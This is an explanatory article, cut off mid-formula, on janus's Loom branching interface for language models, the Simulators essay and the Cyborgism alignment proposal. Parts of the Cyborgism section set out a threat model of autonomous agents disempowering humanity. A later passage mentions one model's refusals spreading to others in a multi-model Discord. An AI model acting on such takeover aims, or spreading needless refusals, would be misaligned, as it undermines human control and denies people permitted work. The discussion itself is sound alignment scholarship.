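# Loom: janus's branching interface for language models

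## From AI Dungeon to a tree of texts, 2020 to 2021

Loom is a program for writing with a language model, an AI system that continues a text. It requests several continuations instead of the one that an ordinary writing assistant shows, keeps them all as branches of a tree, and lets the writer go on from any point on any branch. The pseudonymous researcher janus built it for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and used it for fiction, brainstorming and trying out prompts (the texts a person gives a model to continue).

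AI safety researchers came to Loom mainly through *Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal written mostly by Nicholas Kees, with an appendix by janus. It is about speeding up alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The proposal gives two reasons Loom matters. First, the human does all the steering, by cutting bad branches and following good ones, so the model is useful without having goals of its own. Second, seeing many continuations of one text gives a person a feel for how the model behaves that a single answer does not.

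### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a page.

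In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) recorded next-token probabilities while GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, worked through a multiple-choice physics question. Just before the text stated an acceleration, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and the token "8" had 29%. The "9" led to 9.8 metres per second squared, but the correct answer was 8.9. A program that always takes the most likely token will write 9.8 on every run, while one that draws at random according to these probabilities will write an 8 there in about three runs out of ten and continue from that.

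So one prompt can yield many texts, and their number grows fast with length. If just two tokens are plausible at each of twenty steps, there are 2²⁰ possible texts, more than a million. The probability of any one of them is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The version of GPT-3 that janus first used was a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token. A base model continues documents. If the prompt is a question, the model may answer it, or it may write more questions, because the prompt looks like the start of an exam. The user chooses the kind of document by writing its beginning, and a vague beginning leaves many kinds possible. A chat model such as ChatGPT is a base model trained further to answer as a helpful assistant. janus has worked almost exclusively with base models, because choosing among completions is useful only when they differ.

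### From retries to branches

janus's route to Loom began with a game. In AI Dungeon the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton launched it in April 2019, according to *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, and *Over the years, you have trained yourself to understand the human language*, a study of its second version, puts the number of players above a million by mid-February 2020. The game then ran on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. By the summer of 2020 it offered GPT-3 as well, and janus, in the appendix to *Cyborgism*, recalls it as the only place where the public could use the new model.

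janus was soon spending hours a day there, though hardly playing the game as Walton had designed it. Instead of typing a character's actions, janus let the model write at length, made small edits, and pressed the retry button when a passage went wrong. It went wrong often. Historical scenes slid into surrealism or horror. But janus noticed that the first completion was usually far worse than what a few more tries would bring, at a wait of some 15 seconds each. Retrying also turned up several good continuations of the same passage, and here the game got in the way, because it could save only one. In the blog post that introduced Loom, which *Multiverse Writing* quotes, janus describes the workaround of duplicating a whole adventure and carrying on in the copy. Nothing in the game showed that the copies shared a beginning, so after a few such splits the list of adventures was a muddle.

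janus next kept the alternatives in Google documents with links between them. The documents multiplied too quickly. After that came a canvas program, in which janus pasted the outputs by hand into a branching diagram; to resume a story from some branch, one had to collect its text from several places and put the prompt back together. What janus wanted was a tool that showed a batch of completions side by side, saved the branches as a tree without being told to, and let the user edit the whole prompt as one document. A home-made web app supplied everything but the tree. Behind the scenes it operated many AI Dungeon games at once through an automated browser, and it put up to a dozen completions of the same prompt on the screen.

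The stories then improved so much that janus at times suspected AI Dungeon had installed a stronger model, but it had not. janus credits the improvement to selection, and arithmetic makes that plausible. Choosing one of twelve completions supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information. Ten such choices in a row pick one path out of 12¹⁰, or roughly 62 billion. The user sees only 120 passages along the way and can choose only from what the model generates, but can still steer a story a long way without typing a word.

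One story from this period gave the later program its name. In the middle of a fight, a character stopped to explain how reality was woven and mentioned a "Loom of Time". janus branched the story and nudged another character into asking about it. Further down one of the branches, the model produced an operating manual that described the device's interface and how to use it. janus had not been aiming for a manual, but already wanted such a tool and believes the manual could not have appeared without janus's own choices. On that reading, GPT-3 did not design the interface by itself. The account is also a recollection from 2023, and selecting the best of many completions will occasionally turn up an uncanny one.

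janus then got direct access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and built Loom. It was an undocumented personal tool, but anyone with an OpenAI key was welcome to test it. Loom differed from existing tools in that it could branch. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a collection of janus's essays, notes that AI Dungeon and OpenAI's own test page produced one continuation at a time. janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest path was about 300 pages. The intensive phase lasted only about six months.

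### The multiverse paper

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) offered a theory of this way of writing in a short paper, *Multiversal views on language models*. They call a language model a "multiverse generator" and report on several months of building and testing a branching interface for GPT-3. The paper appeared that April in the proceedings of a workshop on human-computer interaction. *Multiverse Writing* lists Loom as the program that goes with the paper.

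The comparison is with quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement. On a common view, measurement produces one definite outcome. In the physicist Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of a "multiverse", and an observer in one branch can no longer see the others. In the analogy, the prompt is the present and the completions are its futures. Sampling one text is like living through one branch. A program that draws several tokens at the same point and continues from each lays out part of the tree.

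Reynolds and McDonell then distinguish two ways in which a text is open. Dynamic multiplicity means that several futures can follow from one and the same present: the trapped hero may or may not think of a way out. Interpretational multiplicity means that the text leaves the present itself unsettled. A mysterious mentor may already be good or already be evil, and no sentence so far decides it. Different branches will decide it differently, and a writer who compares them may find ambiguities that had gone unnoticed. If s stands for a complete state of affairs that fits the text, the two can be written as

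P(future | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) · P(future | s, text)

where the first factor under the sum carries the interpretational multiplicity and the second the dynamic. The model's output gives only the left-hand side, one token at a time. Splitting it into states and their consequences is something that a reader does.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a simple way to see interpretational multiplicity. A person asks a chat model to think of an object, plays 20 questions with it, and then gives up. The model names an object that fits all of its answers. If the person regenerates this last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because no object was fixed at the start. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that first wrote the object down in notes hidden from the player would stick to it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web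 app for teaching students about this multiplicity.

The 2021 paper's evidence that a branching interface helps writers comes from five beta users. Together with GPT-3, they wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages, and three of them reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before. Reynolds and McDonell say the early results "leave no doubt" about the power of language models as writing assistants.

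These results show very little. The people who built the tool also judged the writing, and no outside reader compared it with anything. No one wrote with GPT-3 in a plain, unbranched editor, so the three users may have been delighted with the model, which was a novelty in early 2021, and indifferent to the tree. Even if the five had been a random sample of writers, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The unflattering findings are more believable. Flaws in the interface could easily damage a user's feeling of owning the work, and when generating text was easy but editing the tree was hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model produced.

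### What the analogy adds

A chess engine is a multiverse generator in the same sense as a language model. An engine such as Stockfish gives each possible move a score sᵢ, and the formula pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) turns the scores into probabilities. A program that repeatedly draws a move and plays it will produce a tree of possible games. People don't find this tree profound, so "multiverse" may sound deep when the branches are stories only because people so readily read worlds into text. The trees differ slightly in form, because different orders of moves can reach the same chess position while different texts always remain distinct, but this hardly saves the analogy.

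The objection seems right about dynamic multiplicity. One prompt has many possible futures, each with a probability, simply because a program samples the model, and the physics adds atmosphere but explains nothing further. The comparison is also misleading in one respect. On the many-worlds view, all the branches exist whether or not anyone looks, and no observer can go back and try another. In Loom, a branch of text exists only once a computer has generated it, and the program is useful because the user can go back whenever they like.

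Interpretational multiplicity is easier to defend. A page of fiction leaves most of its world unstated, unlike a chess position, which is fully visible, and the 20-questions test shows that this has observable effects. But poker has hidden cards, so a poker program shares this feature, and explaining it doesn't require many worlds. Even so, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a philosophical paper, still describes a conversation with a language model as one path through a branching multiverse, where the user can rewind the conversation and run it again.

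Bigelow and colleagues, who cite janus's 2021 post on Loom, measured how much branches differ in substance. At each token position in texts by GPT-3.5, they substituted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each, and checked whether the final answer changed. In one trivia question, the correct name was the most common answer until the 34th token, where the model's text gave a false fact. After that, nearly every continuation ended in the same wrong answer. Such abrupt shifts occurred in 63% of the texts for a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% for a set of exam questions, and none for a coin-flipping task. The figure for short stories was 7%, but each story had to close with one of two given endings and the method counted only which one, so it missed nearly everything a fiction writer would care about.

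*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with far more samples, found that most of the apparent turbulence in the tree was sampling noise, which shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The study resampled two smaller models' answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations for each alternative and 1,000 in a few cases. With the noise reduced, the mix of final answers barely moved over long stretches, with occasional sharp forks between them.

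All three models in these experiments had training beyond next-token prediction, so it is still unknown how often a base model's stories fork. But the square-root rule applies to anyone who judges a model from a screen of completions. If half of all continuations would kill the hero, an estimate of that share from twelve completions has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so one screen may well show four deaths and the next eight.

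## How Loom works, in the first version and in the Obsidian plugin

A session in Loom begins with a prompt, which becomes the root of the tree. The user chooses a point in the text, sets the number and length of completions, and presses a key. The program requests that many completions of the text up to that point and stores each one as a child of the current node.

In an invented example, the prompt reads "Inspector Hale opened the safe and found a" and N is five. In the first four completions, Hale finds a letter from his wife, a smaller safe, a list of twelve names with his own at the bottom, and a gun. The third completion, with the list, also includes an unrelated phone call to his mother. The fifth breaks off after a line and turns into a review of the novel, as can happen with base models. The user likes the list, cuts the phone call, and generates five more completions from the end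 of the shortened passage. Three rounds later, every continuation has become a car chase. The user goes back to the last node before the cars appeared and either opens a sibling that had looked second best or generates five new ones. The chase stays in the tree in case it is useful later.

In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus calls this procedure "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing candidates from a distribution, testing each one and discarding those that fail. In Loom, the candidates come from the model and the user judges which to keep. The procedure is iterative because each completion the user keeps becomes part of the next prompt. janus does not fix the number of completions in advance, but generates them until one is good enough. This takes fewer than five on average in some situations and more than a hundred in others. janus usually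 branches again within a paragraph.

### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose that one completion in ten is good enough and that the draws are independent. These figures are illustrative. The chance that at least one of N completions is good enough is then

1 − 0.9ᴺ

which is 41% for N = 5 and 90% for N = 22. Now suppose that a text needs ten good steps in a row. With 22 draws at each step, the chance of getting through all ten is about 35%. With five draws it is roughly one in 7,500, and with a single draw it is one in ten billion.

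If one continuation in ten is good enough, a user who keeps drawing until one passes needs ten draws per step on average, or about a hundred for a ten-step text. Someone who generated complete ten-step texts and read each to the end would need ten billion on average to find one that was good throughout. Most of Loom's practical value comes from this difference: when the user chooses at every step, the draws needed for each step add up instead of multiplying.

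The same reasoning explains why janus branches so often. If each sentence has a 60% chance of being acceptable, a five-sentence paragraph has only a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance. A user who generates whole paragraphs will read about 64 sentences to get one good paragraph, while a user who branches after every sentence will read about eight. But the second user has to make a decision at every sentence, and often can't tell from one sentence whether it is worth continuing, so branching once per paragraph is a compromise.

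In practice the chance of a good completion changes as the text grows, because a model continues the text it is given, and a clumsy passage makes more clumsy passages likely. janus makes this point in the introduction to *Language Ex Machina*, an essay generated by the base model code-davinci-002 from little more than a heading. janus chose the branches in Loom and made occasional small edits. Keeping a senseless passage would have harmed everything generated after it. So strict choices early on should make later steps easier, and a careless choice may do more harm than the formula suggests.

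Each pick among N completions contributes at most log₂ N bits, so twenty picks among eight contribute at most 20 × 3 = 60 bits. The true figure is lower whenever several completions are nearly the same or the choice was predictable. Claude Shannon estimated that English prose carries about one bit per letter, so 60 bits is the information in ten or twelve words. If each pick adds a paragraph of a hundred words, the user has steered a 2,000-word text with about as much information as one short sentence contains.

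janus also thinks of the user's part in bits. *Cyborgism* has janus recalling the "bits of selection" that went into the early stories, and the impression that far more came out of the system than went in. janus could control any feature of a story, but only so many at once for a given amount of interaction. That is what the arithmetic would lead one to expect. Three bits are plenty to decide whether Hale is guilty, but they can't also settle the weather, the style and the name of his dog. The model fills in the rest.

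If the model has no chance of producing what the user wants, drawing more completions won't help, and the user has to write something. In that case janus usually writes half a sentence, sometimes a single word, which changes the distribution that the next completions are drawn from.

### The Python Loom

The first Loom is a desktop program written in Python. Its code is public on GitHub, where socketteer, in *loom*, calls it "unstable and poorly documented". A user has to install Python and several libraries, supply a key from a model provider, start the program from the command line, and load a tree to read. A separate set of guides to an alpha release, also titled *loom*, is more thorough, but its front page describes Loom mostly with passages that Loom produced about itself.

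The program has two main views. The read view shows the path from the root to the current node as one continuous text, so Hale's story reads like an ordinary draft. A bar beside the text lets the user move around the tree. The visualize view draws the tree, including the points where Hale's story could have gone differently. There the user can open and close branches, edit nodes in place and rearrange them.

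Several commands change the tree's structure or how much of it is shown. Splitting cuts a node in two at a chosen point. If the list of names is good and the phone call is not, the user can split the third completion between them and branch from the first half without deleting the call. Merging joins a node to its parent or its children, which is useful once the user is satisfied with a paragraph built from a chain of single-sentence nodes. Hoisting shows one node as though it were the root and hides everything outside its subtree. This makes little difference in a tree of a few dozen nodes but helps in one the size of janus's largest.

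Editing is more complicated than in a word processor because if the user rewrites a passage that already has children, those children continue a text that no longer exists. Hale may now find a key, for example, while the next scene still mentions a list. One command therefore saves an edit as a new sibling, leaving the old version and its descendants intact. Another lets the user select a single token and step through the alternatives to it, which socketteer calls counterfactual tokens. The program can also colour the text by the probability the model assigned to each token. This gives the user some idea of where a small change is likely to be natural and where it would be unlikely under the model.

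A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, about 2,000 tokens (some 1,500 words) for the original GPT-3, so once a story is longer than that, the model no longer receives its beginning. AI Dungeon already let players pin facts that the game would keep supplying to the model. Loom has a hidden memory that the user can change from node to node, so different branches can have different facts. If Hale burns the list in one branch and hides it in another, each branch needs its own reminder.

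In a tree, each node has exactly one parent, but different branches of a story can lead to the same scene. Whether Hale burns the list or loses it on a train, he may end up in the same courtroom. A tree has to include the courtroom scene twice, and correcting one copy doesn't change the other. Reynolds and McDonell therefore consider nodes with several parents, and even cycles, in which a path returns to an earlier node. But a model needs a single text to continue. A courtroom scene with two parents has two histories, so the user must choose one, or the program must send only the part they share. With a cycle, the history could be any length. The Python program's command for changing a node's parent only moves a scene from one branch to another.

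### Branching by probability

So far the user has decided where to branch and how often. A program that branched automatically at fixed intervals, with say three children every ten tokens, would put many branches in useless places. For example, "once upon a" has only one sensible next token, so forcing an alternative there would spoil the sentence. Reynolds and McDonell instead propose adaptive branching, in which the program draws new tokens at a given point until their combined probability reaches a threshold.

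Suppose that after "Inspector Hale opened the safe and found a" the model gives these probabilities, which are again invented:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| letter | 45% |
| key | 25% |
| list | 12% |
| gun | 8% |
| all others together | 10% |

With a threshold of 80%, a program that draws "letter", "key" and "list" stops after those three, because their probabilities add up to 82%. If it draws "gun" and "list" first, it must also draw both "key" and "letter", and the story gets four branches. After "once upon a", where "time" may have a probability of 99%, the program will almost always stop at one. It therefore creates more branches where the model is less certain, and the resulting tree has long unbranched stretches between clusters of branches.

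But adaptive branching will split the text wherever a model gives words like "big" and "large" similar probabilities, even if the choice doesn't affect the story. The model may also give a word 95% probability when a rare alternative would change the plot. A high threshold catches more of these alternatives but also adds many more trivial branches. Even three branches per token would give 3²⁰ paths after twenty tokens, about 3.5 billion, so the program also needs a rule for when to stop.

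The block multiverse view, a later addition to the Python program, draws such a tree of tokens as a diagram. Each possible next token is a block whose height is proportional to its probability. The blocks for the tokens that could follow it are stacked to its right, within its height, so the height of any block shows the probability of the whole path that leads to it. In the example, "letter" takes up 45% of the column. If "addressed" has a probability of 40% after "letter", its block takes up 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of the full height.

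Blocks shrink quickly. After ten tokens with a probability of 50% each, a path has about a thousandth of the original height, or one pixel on a screen a thousand pixels high. The user can therefore click on a block to zoom in, a step that socketteer calls renormalizing. The program rescales the diagram so that the chosen block fills it, which amounts to dividing by that block's probability:

P(path | chosen block) = P(path) / P(chosen block)

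Clicking "letter" enlarges the block for "addressed" from 18% of the height to 0.18 / 0.45 = 40%. The user can then click "Propagate" to compute the next part of the tree from there. The user can also type in a continuation that someone actually wrote, and the program marks its blocks in black. A thin black block shows where the model gave a low probability to what the person wrote.

This view reads the probabilities directly, so it avoids the sampling noise of a screen of completions, but it covers only the next few tokens. Whether Hale survives the book depends on thousands of tokens, so to estimate that, the user still has to generate completions and count the outcomes. The view also works only with models whose provider reports token probabilities.

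### Loomsidian

In May 2023 a developer called celeste released a second Loom as a plugin for Obsidian, a program that stores notes as text files on the user's own computer. Users often call the plugin Loomsidian. According to the description reproduced in tel-0s's *loom(sidian)*, it was meant to be easier to use and extend than the original.

When the user places the cursor in a note and presses Ctrl+Space, the plugin creates n children of the current node, each with a different completion of the text up to the cursor. The right-hand sidebar holds the tree and the settings. Another pane shows the full text of the current node and its siblings, so the user can compare completions without opening each one. Alt with the up and down arrows moves between siblings, Alt+Left goes to the parent, and Alt+Right goes to the last visited child. Other keys split a node at the cursor, copy it, delete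 it or fold it. Shift-clicking a passage in the note jumps to its node.

The plugin began with three model providers, OpenAI, Cohere and TextSynth. *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a later copy of the description, also lists Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The plugin can also connect to a proxy server called "cd2", which appears to stand for code-davinci-002, one of the base models that janus preferred. The description recommends the plugin particularly for experiments with base models. The Python Loom can use OpenAI and two smaller providers, GooseAI and AI21, or run a model on the user's own machine. The example in its instructions is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so the Python program was still receiving changes after the plugin came out.

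For a writer, the main difference is where each version runs. The Python Loom is a separate program with its own window, file format and many keyboard shortcuts. Loomsidian runs inside Obsidian, where people already keep their notes, and uses Obsidian's ordinary editor. The plugin's description covers little beyond generating, comparing and moving between branches. The plugin is easier to write with, but the Python version is better for studying a model because it has the block multiverse and counterfactual tokens.

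Neither program reached a mass audience. system3.md's *Loom*, an undated page of download statistics, lists 59 versions of the plugin and 6,302 total downloads, with a daily high of 63 in September 2024. The total can include updates and downloads by people who tried the plugin only once, so it probably had far fewer regular users.

### How use goes wrong

The most common problem is that there is too much to read. If a user expands every branch five times with N = 5, the tree will hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 passages. At a hundred words each, that is about 390,000 words, or 26 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. No one expands every branch by hand, but even the disciplined procedure, with ten steps of 22 completions each, means reading up to 22,000 words to obtain a text of 1,000. In janus's largest tree, the longest path made up about 3% of the pages.

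Reynolds and McDonell list information overload among the problems of their interface. To reduce it, the Python program marks visited nodes and offers bookmarks, chapters, a search function and an archive for unwanted branches. These features help the user find a passage again, but judging forty new ones is no easier, and a tired reader is likely to accept a completion they would have rejected an hour earlier.

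Passive choosing is harder to notice. The early testers slid into it, and the Python program makes generating text easier than editing it. One key produces a batch of completions, but to change a passage the user has to switch on editing and then save the result. Loomsidian should do better, since its text is always open for typing, though this is a guess from the design. A user can write few words and still choose actively. janus writes very little by hand, but says that the choices in *Language Ex Machina* were made with "something like a destination in mind". A user who picks whichever completion is most entertaining presses the same keys, but the story goes wherever the model tends to take it.

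The third complaint is that the finished text does not feel like one's own. janus's experience was the opposite. In the comments on *Language Ex Machina*, janus calls the content "very much due to me", despite having written almost none of the words, and says that most of the ideas were janus's own or too similar to be an accident. janus could have supplied those ideas through selection alone. Three hundred choices among five completions would carry up to about 700 bits, roughly the information in 120 words of prose, which can be enough to state an essay's main ideas. But someone who keeps only the passages that ring true will end up with a text that resembles their own thinking whether or not they had the thoughts beforehand, and they may not be able to tell whether they did.

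Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the selection had achieved anything. A critic wrote that "curated babble is still babble". janus replied that several people had called the essay one of the most profound things they had ever read. The critic then pointed to dead links and a quotation that the physicist Richard Feynman never wrote. Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) takes a position closer to janus's, arguing that AI output becomes worth reading when someone adds information to it through extensive search, careful prompting and strict curation. The critic's examples suggest that selection improves only what the person selecting checks for, so even hundreds of bits of careful choice can leave a text no more accurate. janus was choosing for ideas and had warned readers that not everything in the essay was true, so a false quotation that served the ideas could pass every round.

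## Simulators and cyborgism, 2022 to 2023

After six intensive months with GPT-3, janus turned to explaining to others what kind of system it was. The main result was the essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022, when janus worked at Conjecture, an AI alignment startup.

janus argued that a base model is not an agent, a genie or an oracle, the three kinds of advanced AI that AI safety researchers had mostly argued about in the 2010s. *Janus' Simulators*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, defines the three. An agent has a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, and pursues it without further instructions. A genie carries out an order, such as writing an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. An oracle only answers questions, such as how best to stop global warming.

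### One predictor, many characters

A base model differs from an oracle because of how training scores it. The model receives a piece of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is

−ln P(the token that actually came next)

and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty smaller. Suppose, to invent a case, that 70% of writers who begin a sentence with "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% has an average penalty of about 1.39. One that gives them 70% and 30% has a penalty of about 0.61, the lowest possible. So training rewards a base model for making people's mistakes as often as people make them, while an oracle would answer "Canberra" every time.

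A base model also does not carry out orders as a genie would. If the prompt is "Write an angry letter to the coal industry", the most likely continuation may be the next exercise on a worksheet.

janus argued that training doesn't make a base model an agent, because the model never receives its own output as input while it learns to predict. It therefore can't lower its loss by steering the text towards something easier to predict, and training gives it no incentive to influence what comes next. Gwern had suggested that heavy users come to see GPT as an agent that wants only to play roles. janus replied that such an agent should try to make its texts more predictable and to avoid being shut down, and reported seeing no evidence of an agent behind the roles.

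GPT-3's stories are full of characters who plan, lie and persuade. janus distinguishes the model from these characters by comparing it to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, the failure is evidence about the student, even though the laws of physics govern everything the student does. Similarly, the model is a "simulator", the rule by which a text develops, and the characters are "simulacra", which develop according to that rule. The same model can continue a scene with a detective and a murderer in it without sharing either one's aims. The general claim, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability.

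This argument concerns what training rewards, but a trained network may also pick up habits that were not rewarded. janus allows for this by restricting the theory to models in which training has produced the intended result. The theory also does not imply that every output is harmless, because a simulated agent can hurt people if a program lets it act in the world, even if the underlying model has no goal. The safety of a base model therefore depends on which text it is continuing and what the surrounding program does with the output.

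If the theory is right, a single completion is a poor guide to what a base model can do. The prompt leaves some things open, including how competent the imagined author is, and each completion fills them in differently. A user can rewrite the prompt to suggest a better author. Loom is designed for another method, which is to draw several completions and keep one that a better author might have written.

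The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) describes an example from janus's experiments. GPT-3 is writing a Victorian story when a character takes out a cell phone. The model continues as if a person had written that sentence on purpose. A dream or a simulation would explain the phone, so the characters start to discuss whether their world is real. In Loom, a user can drop the branch with the phone to keep the story Victorian, or continue it if they prefer the new story.

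### The case for cyborgs

Kees and janus published *Cyborgism* in February 2023. Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, had coined the word. OpenAI had recently released a plan for alignment research in which AI assistants would do more and more of the work while people mostly supervised. Kees thought people were trying to fit GPT into a job designed for a human, much as the first car designers had replaced the horse with an engine and left the carriage as it was.

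Kees lists four shortcomings of GPT for that job: it doesn't pursue a goal, it loses coherence over a long text, it has no information about its present situation beyond the prompt, and the quality of its output varies wildly. A company that wants a dependable assistant will try to fix all four. But an AI system would need the same improvements to take control of the future away from people, so making them also brings dangerous agents closer. Building a genie or an oracle doesn't avoid the problem, because a good oracle has to try to answer the question, break it into parts and keep track of them, which is most of what an agent does.

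Until someone fixes the four weaknesses, an AI research assistant will be good only for narrow tasks. Kees expects that once the weaknesses are fixed, dangerous agents will be close, which would leave little time to use the assistants for alignment.

The proposal is to leave the model as it is and have a human supply what it lacks. Because the generated text has no goal of its own, the user can steer it in any direction. Because the model has only its prompt as context, it can approach a problem afresh, which people find hard. It can also adopt any point of view, or accept an impossible premise and reason from it. Even the variation in quality is useful if the user keeps only the best output.

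Invented numbers can illustrate this last claim. Suppose that a chat model's answers average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a base model's completions average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If each model is sampled once, the chat model's answer is usually better. But if quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 6.8 for the chat model and 7.3 for the base model. The base model's advantage disappears if the user can't tell which completion is best. A novelist often can, but much of the work in alignment research is telling a good argument from one that only sounds good.

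Kees defines a cyborg as a person and a model thinking together, with only the person's preferences setting the direction. In practice, Kees proposes building more tools like Loom and training alignment researchers to predict a model's behaviour well enough to steer it closely. One suggested tool would show how early in the computation the model's prediction stopped changing, as a clue to how hard the prediction was. In the longer term, Kees imagines models tuned to individual researchers, who could then share them, and prompts that include readings of brain activity, but warns that these ideas are extremely speculative.

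The argument depends heavily on the premise that an autonomous agent will eventually disempower humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. Someone who expects developers to make capable agents safe has little reason to leave the four weaknesses unfixed. The argument about speeding up dangerous AI also seems weaker than the rest, since large companies were going to fix those weaknesses regardless of what a few alignment researchers did. But that doesn't affect the other half of the case. Base models already existed, and if people could get useful work out of them without waiting for agents, it made sense to try.

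Kees also saw that it would be hard to maintain the distinction between tool and agent. A better shape or better sights make a missile more accurate, but at some point the easiest improvement is a computer that steers it. Developers of tools for cyborgs could be tempted to take the same step. Every choice in Loom leaves a record of the options and the one a person preferred, and a developer could train a model on these records to make the choices itself. Kees asks researchers to be vigilant about this temptation but has no way to remove it.

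### A server, a wiki and a workshop

The proposal invited readers to a Discord server where its supporters were gathering. Several of them wrote follow-ups, collected in the series *Cyborgism*, on subjects such as collective identity and the use of language models in philosophy. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), a guide for newcomers, mentions research on cyborgism at that year's AI Safety Camp and at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), 60 people took part that summer, and janus and Kees were among the 15 mentors. One of the programme's nine workshops was about exploring base models with Loom.

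One reader of the proposal tried Loom, found it fun but frustrating, and was told in the comments that the open-source version was old and hard to use, while the newer ones were proprietary or closed to the public. Conjecture had a version called Bonsai, apparently for internal use. Loomsidian came out three months after the proposal and partly met the need for a usable public version.

The community also built a wiki. Its page *Janus* describes janus both as a pseudonymous alignment researcher and as a "made-up character", and counts Loom among the "mythological artifacts" that janus had brought into reality. It lists janus as a founder of Conjecture, while Alexander says only that janus worked there, so the page is more reliable as an example of the group's style than as a record of anyone's career.

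By 2024 part of the group had moved on to a different kind of project. *Act I*, a funding appeal on Manifund by the developer ampdot, describes an invitation-only Discord project in which several people and several models talk in the same channels. Models can start conversations and choose whom to answer. janus was its most active human member. ampdot calls the researchers and the AI agents "coequal members", so the project drops the rule that only the human steers. This arrangement let members watch how models affect one another, for example when one model's refusals spread to others.

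### janus as a witness

Most of the evidence for cyborgism in 2023 came from janus. The tree of about 10,000 pages showed that one person could sustain a very long branching text. janus had also used GPT-3 to draft posts from outlines, criticise ideas in the voices of simulated alignment researchers, and write imaginary comment sections for unfinished posts. It became a running joke that any idea a collaborator suggested had already appeared in GPT's output days or months before.

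The joke is weak evidence that the model was ahead. Thousands of pages of speculation about AI will contain something that resembles almost any later idea, and nobody counted the suggestions that led nowhere. And if an idea went unused until a colleague proposed it, the model's version had contributed little to the research.

janus curated the essay *Language Ex Machina* from code-davinci-002's output and published it partly as a demonstration of cyborgism for alignment research. janus said that making it had helped to form and express many ideas central to *Simulators*. The model had produced the text about a year before publication, so the text predates *Simulators*. One passage compares how a language model moves a text forward in time to how Schrödinger's equation moves a photon, and *Simulators* makes a similar comparison with physics. But Reynolds and McDonell had already compared language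 models to quantum mechanics in February 2021, so code-davinci-002 didn't originate the analogy.

janus singles out one idea in the essay as the most novel. If physics were fully deterministic, its laws and the starting state would settle everything that ever happened. Each random outcome adds information that wasn't there before, so much of the world's complexity may come from chance, just as much of a generated text's detail comes from sampling. janus later found the same thought in Seth Lloyd's book *Programming the Universe*. A reader also objected that true randomness isn't necessary, since a fully deterministic generator of random-looking numbers would give a model equally varied text. So Loom led its most experienced user to an idea that was new to that user, already in print, and open to an obvious objection. A good conversation or an afternoon in a library can do as much, though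 that is not nothing.

According to janus, GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because it was too weak and because contributing to alignment is hard. *Simulators* contains some passages by GPT-3, but janus says the model didn't help very much with the writing. The benefits janus claims are indirect. Long hours with the model taught janus how such systems behave, made it easier to notice odd phenomena such as mode collapse (a loss of variety, discussed in a later section), and served as practice for steering stronger models. In 2020, for example, janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, two years before most researchers recognised its value.

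janus produced enormous trees with Loom and developed ideas about language models that other researchers found useful, so such results are possible. But one person's account can't establish how often other people would get them, or what caused them. janus says that others who used GPT-3 heavily also discovered chain-of-thought prompting early, so time spent with the model may have mattered more than branching. As with the five beta users of 2021, nobody compared branching with plain use of the same model.

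### Objections from 2023

In a comment on the proposal, the machine learning researcher David Krueger objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. He considered this the most fundamental objection. The reply was that the same question arises for any system that includes a human, and that answering it was the point of the project. Another commenter added that the combination of person and machine might fail by developing aims that neither had before, rather than through what looked like a struggle between them.

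A third reader liked the proposal but thought it was false to say without qualification that the human does the steering, because a lot of steering happens inside the model's completions. That seems right. A user who chooses among eight paragraphs is choosing among directions the model produced, and a persuasive character can also change what the user wants. One could measure some of this by giving the same person the same question with two different models. If the person's conclusions differed more between models than between repeated sessions with one model, the model would be doing much of the steering. The definition of a cyborg assumes that the person keeps control, and Kees acknowledged that researchers still had to make such intuitions about agency precise.

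Several readers doubted that the gain could be large. They cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a process speeds up when only part of it becomes faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

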